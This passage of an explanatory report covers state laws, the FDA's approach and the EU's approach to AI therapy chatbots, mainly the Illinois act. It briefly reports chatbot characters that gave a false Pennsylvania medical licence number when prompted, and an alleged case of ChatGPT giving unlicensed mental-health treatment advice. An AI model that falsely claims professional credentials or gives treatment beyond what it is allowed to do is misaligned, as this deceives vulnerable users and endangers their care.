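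If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help with the notes, the client must first receive written notice of the software and its purpose, then consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. The four prohibitions apply even with consent, so a therapist's software cannot detect the client's emotions even if the client authorises it.

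The act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with experience of mental illness or addiction, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. After a hearing, the department can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm. The act does not define what counts as one violation. For an app with 500 users in Illinois, the maximum fine might be $10,000 if offering the app is one violation, or $5 million if serving each user is a separate violation.

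The act's definition of a licensed professional also excludes physicians, including psychiatrists, so its limits on using AI do not apply to them. Read literally, the act would even prevent psychiatrists from offering therapy, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

### Three products under the act

General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case because a company can argue that it offers a tool for writing and answering questions, and that any therapeutic purpose comes from the user. That argument is weaker if the chatbot calls itself the user's therapist or leads them through a course of CBT. AEI, a US think tank, points out that a single AI conversation can combine medical advice, peer counselling, education and friendship, which the law has traditionally kept apart.

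A wellness app that teaches breathing exercises and is marketed as self-help probably qualifies for the exemption, but an app marketed as "AI therapy" does not. Many apps fall in between. They hold open-ended conversations about anxiety but state in their terms that they do not provide therapy. That disclaimer may not exempt them, because the act covers services that "improve" mental health as well as those that treat an illness.

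Ash Therapy, which offers a counselling chatbot, blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clarity, according to Particle's *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. Users who lose access may turn to ChatGPT instead. It is unclear whether that would make them safer, because commercial therapy chatbots also performed poorly in the small test of replies to signs of serious illness.

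The act is clearest about software that assists a clinician. Suppose a counsellor records a session with a client who avoids seminars. With the client's consent, software may transcribe the session and draft the notes. It may also draft a reminder of the next appointment and, if the counsellor approves, suggest that the client attend one seminar this week. But it may not label the client's voice "anxious" or message him to talk through his fear.

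### Personality estimates and crisis alarms

The act does not mention personality or define "mental states". The term probably doesn't cover an estimate of openness. Neuroticism is less clear, because software may infer it from the same despairing sentences that reveal a low mood. A therapist could avoid the problem by giving the client a questionnaire and having the software add up the answers.

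Even with a lawful estimate of a client's personality, a therapist in Illinois could do little of what the 2022 proposal described. The therapist would have to approve any exercises chosen to suit a trait. Adapting the chatbot's tone would be pointless because the chatbot would not be allowed to hold a therapeutic conversation with the client.

The act prevents a therapist from using software to detect emotions, even though the therapist could check the software's estimates against what the client says. None of the act's limits apply to a company that does not offer therapy, so it can use the same software with no clinician involved, although privacy law may restrict what it does with the estimates.

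The ban on detecting mental states could also affect crisis alarms. A program that scans clients' messages for suicidal intent arguably detects a mental state, and the act has no exception for emergencies. A clinic that wanted software to page the night counsellor when the student writes about "going on" would need legal advice first. OpenAI can scan ChatGPT users' messages without breaking this rule because it does not employ therapists to treat them. The department could reduce the problem by announcing that it does not consider crisis alarms violations.

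### What other states have enacted

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans by November 2026, though "ban" is too strong a word for some of their laws. The table draws on *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) and *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a review of the statutes published by the makers of a mental-health app.

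| State | In force | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | No AI that claims to be a therapist or doctor, or that its maker has "specifically programmed" to provide mental-health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI talk therapeutically with clients |
| Vermont | June 2026 | A professional must provide the service, except in approved research |
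| Tennessee | July 2026 | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental-health professional |
| Maine | July 2026 | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice |
| Colorado | August 2026 | AI may talk therapeutically with a professional's client only if the professional takes part in real time |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 | Close to the Illinois act |

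Accounts of Rhode Island's law differ on the date. Orrick's *Rhode Island* and Moen give June 2026, while Digital Health Insights (2026) and Becker's Behavioral Health give January 2027.

Small differences in wording change what these state laws allow. ChatGPT would probably fall outside Nevada's ban on AI that is "specifically programmed" for mental-health care, but not outside the state's ban on claiming to be a therapist. Vermont's research exception would allow an approved trial like Therabot's, but the Illinois act has no such exception. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), a therapist could use a chatbot with a client during a joint session, but could not leave it running overnight and read the transcript in the morning.

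Utah permits mental-health chatbots but regulates them. According to Moen, a chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. Its operator may not sell users' health information or messages, or use the messages to target advertisements. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation, and a company that has filed a safety policy gains a legal defence. The student could use such a chatbot at one in the morning and know that it was a program, but these rules would not require a person to help her. The operator could also adapt the chatbot to her personality, as long as it did not share her data.

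California's governor vetoed a bill on AI therapy, but the state has a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It requires a notice that the user is talking to AI and a protocol for referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. Moen found 12 such laws in 11 states. Oregon's version, which takes effect in January 2027, also lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a crisis protocol as a procedure for recognising danger and directing the user to help such as the 988 line. A company could therefore comply without alerting any human, as it could with the American Psychological Association's minimum.

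### Enforcement and free speech

Particle reports that the Illinois department investigates complaints from the public. The department does not appear to have announced a fine under the act. Complaints may be rare, because satisfied users have no reason to complain and someone whose chatbot supports their delusion may not notice that anything is wrong.

Other cases don't depend on an AI-therapy law. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, over chatbots that claimed to hold medical licences. Reporters then looked into ten popular companion and role-playing chatbot sites, and characters on five gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental-health problems (CBS News, 2026, *ChatGPT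 gave a man unlicensed medical advice*).

President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, but six months later some were increasingly doing so (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). The constitutional right to free speech may be a more serious obstacle to state regulation. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the US Supreme Court considered Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The court held that the ban, as applied to one counsellor's talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint and that lower courts should have examined it more strictly. *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the ruling raises questions about how far licensing boards can regulate harmful practices that consist of speech.

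A chatbot company could argue that Illinois also restricts speech because of its content, since the state allows conversations about football but not ones meant to treat depression. Illinois could reply that its act favours no viewpoint and only reserves a profession for qualified people, as licensing laws generally do. A court would also have to decide whether a chatbot's replies count as anyone's protected speech. No company appears to have challenged the Illinois act on these grounds.

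### The FDA's line between a device and a wellness product

Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. A low-risk product that only encourages a healthy lifestyle counts as general wellness, and the FDA does not require its maker to prove that it works. The maker's claims are important evidence of intent. A company that says its app "helps you unwind after a hard day" may therefore avoid review, but it would need review if it said the same app treated major depression. Even without claims about disease, the app could still be restricted in Illinois, where improving mental health can count as therapy.

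This gives companies a reason to describe a counselling chatbot as modestly as possible, even if many of its users are ill. In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss AI for mental health, including clinical evidence, products that combine diagnosis with treatment, and generative AI. According to Mondaq, a legal-news site, experts called for a clearer boundary between devices and wellness products and wanted the FDA to distinguish products that people obtain for themselves from those prescribed with clinical oversight.

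On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI, not only those for mental health. It contains 26 questions and proposes rating a device's risk partly by how independently it acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale that runs from information that leaves the decision to the user, through information that directs an action, to actions the software takes with or without supervision. A chatbot that explains CBT would rank low, one that tells a particular patient which exercise to do would rank higher, and one that changes the patient's treatment plan by itself would rank near the top. Changing only the chatbot's tone would not raise its rank, but using a personality estimate to choose exercises might.

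The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also suggests evaluating devices by their competencies before they go on sale, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. A counselling chatbot, for example, might be tested on whether it recognises an indirect sign of suicidal intent late in a long conversation. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The agency left that question open and stressed that its paper neither changes policy nor sets out what evidence companies will need.

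The developer of a general-purpose model could also file technical information with the FDA for medical device makers to rely on. The filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). This arrangement would suit a product like Therabot, whose underlying models change. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that patients, clinicians and companies had sent the FDA hundreds of comments. In the agency's separate discussions of digital mental-health products, patient groups called for broader oversight of generative AI, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

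### No authorised chatbot, but a pilot programme

No generative chatbot for a mental-health condition appears to have FDA authorisation. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. However, Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes a cleared product, UpDoc, that uses an AI voice to communicate with patients. The voice has a limited role, and Innolitics considers Limbic's Unpacked the first product to do substantial clinical work with the FDA's explicit knowledge.

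Unpacked uses an AI voice to deliver CBT to people with significant depression or anxiety who have Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. It is part of the TEMPO pilot programme, in which the FDA chooses not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale. In return, companies collect data on patients' outcomes and must later apply for authorisation, according to JD Supra's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins*. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* adds that devices in the pilot must be for treatment supervised by a clinician and that patients must give special consent.

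By 21 August 2026, the FDA had selected four companies for the pilot. The other one working on mental health is SonderMind, whose app is for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who also receive therapy or medication, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. The FDA has not yet evaluated how well the devices work for these uses, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), so a place in the pilot is not proof of benefit.

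A clinician remains responsible for each patient who uses Unpacked, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*. This meets the principle that most professional bodies support, but probably not Illinois law, which bars licensed therapists from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations, even under supervision. The FDA has waived only its own requirements, so unless federal law overrides state law, Limbic could offer the service in one state while clinicians who use it in another could be fined.

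The European Union also classifies software by its intended purpose, but software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. Britain applies a similar test, although its older rules let makers of some low-risk software declare their own compliance. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from people's faces, voices or other bodily data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A university counselling service in the EU might therefore lawfully use software to detect distress in a student's voice, while a licensed counsellor in Illinois could not.
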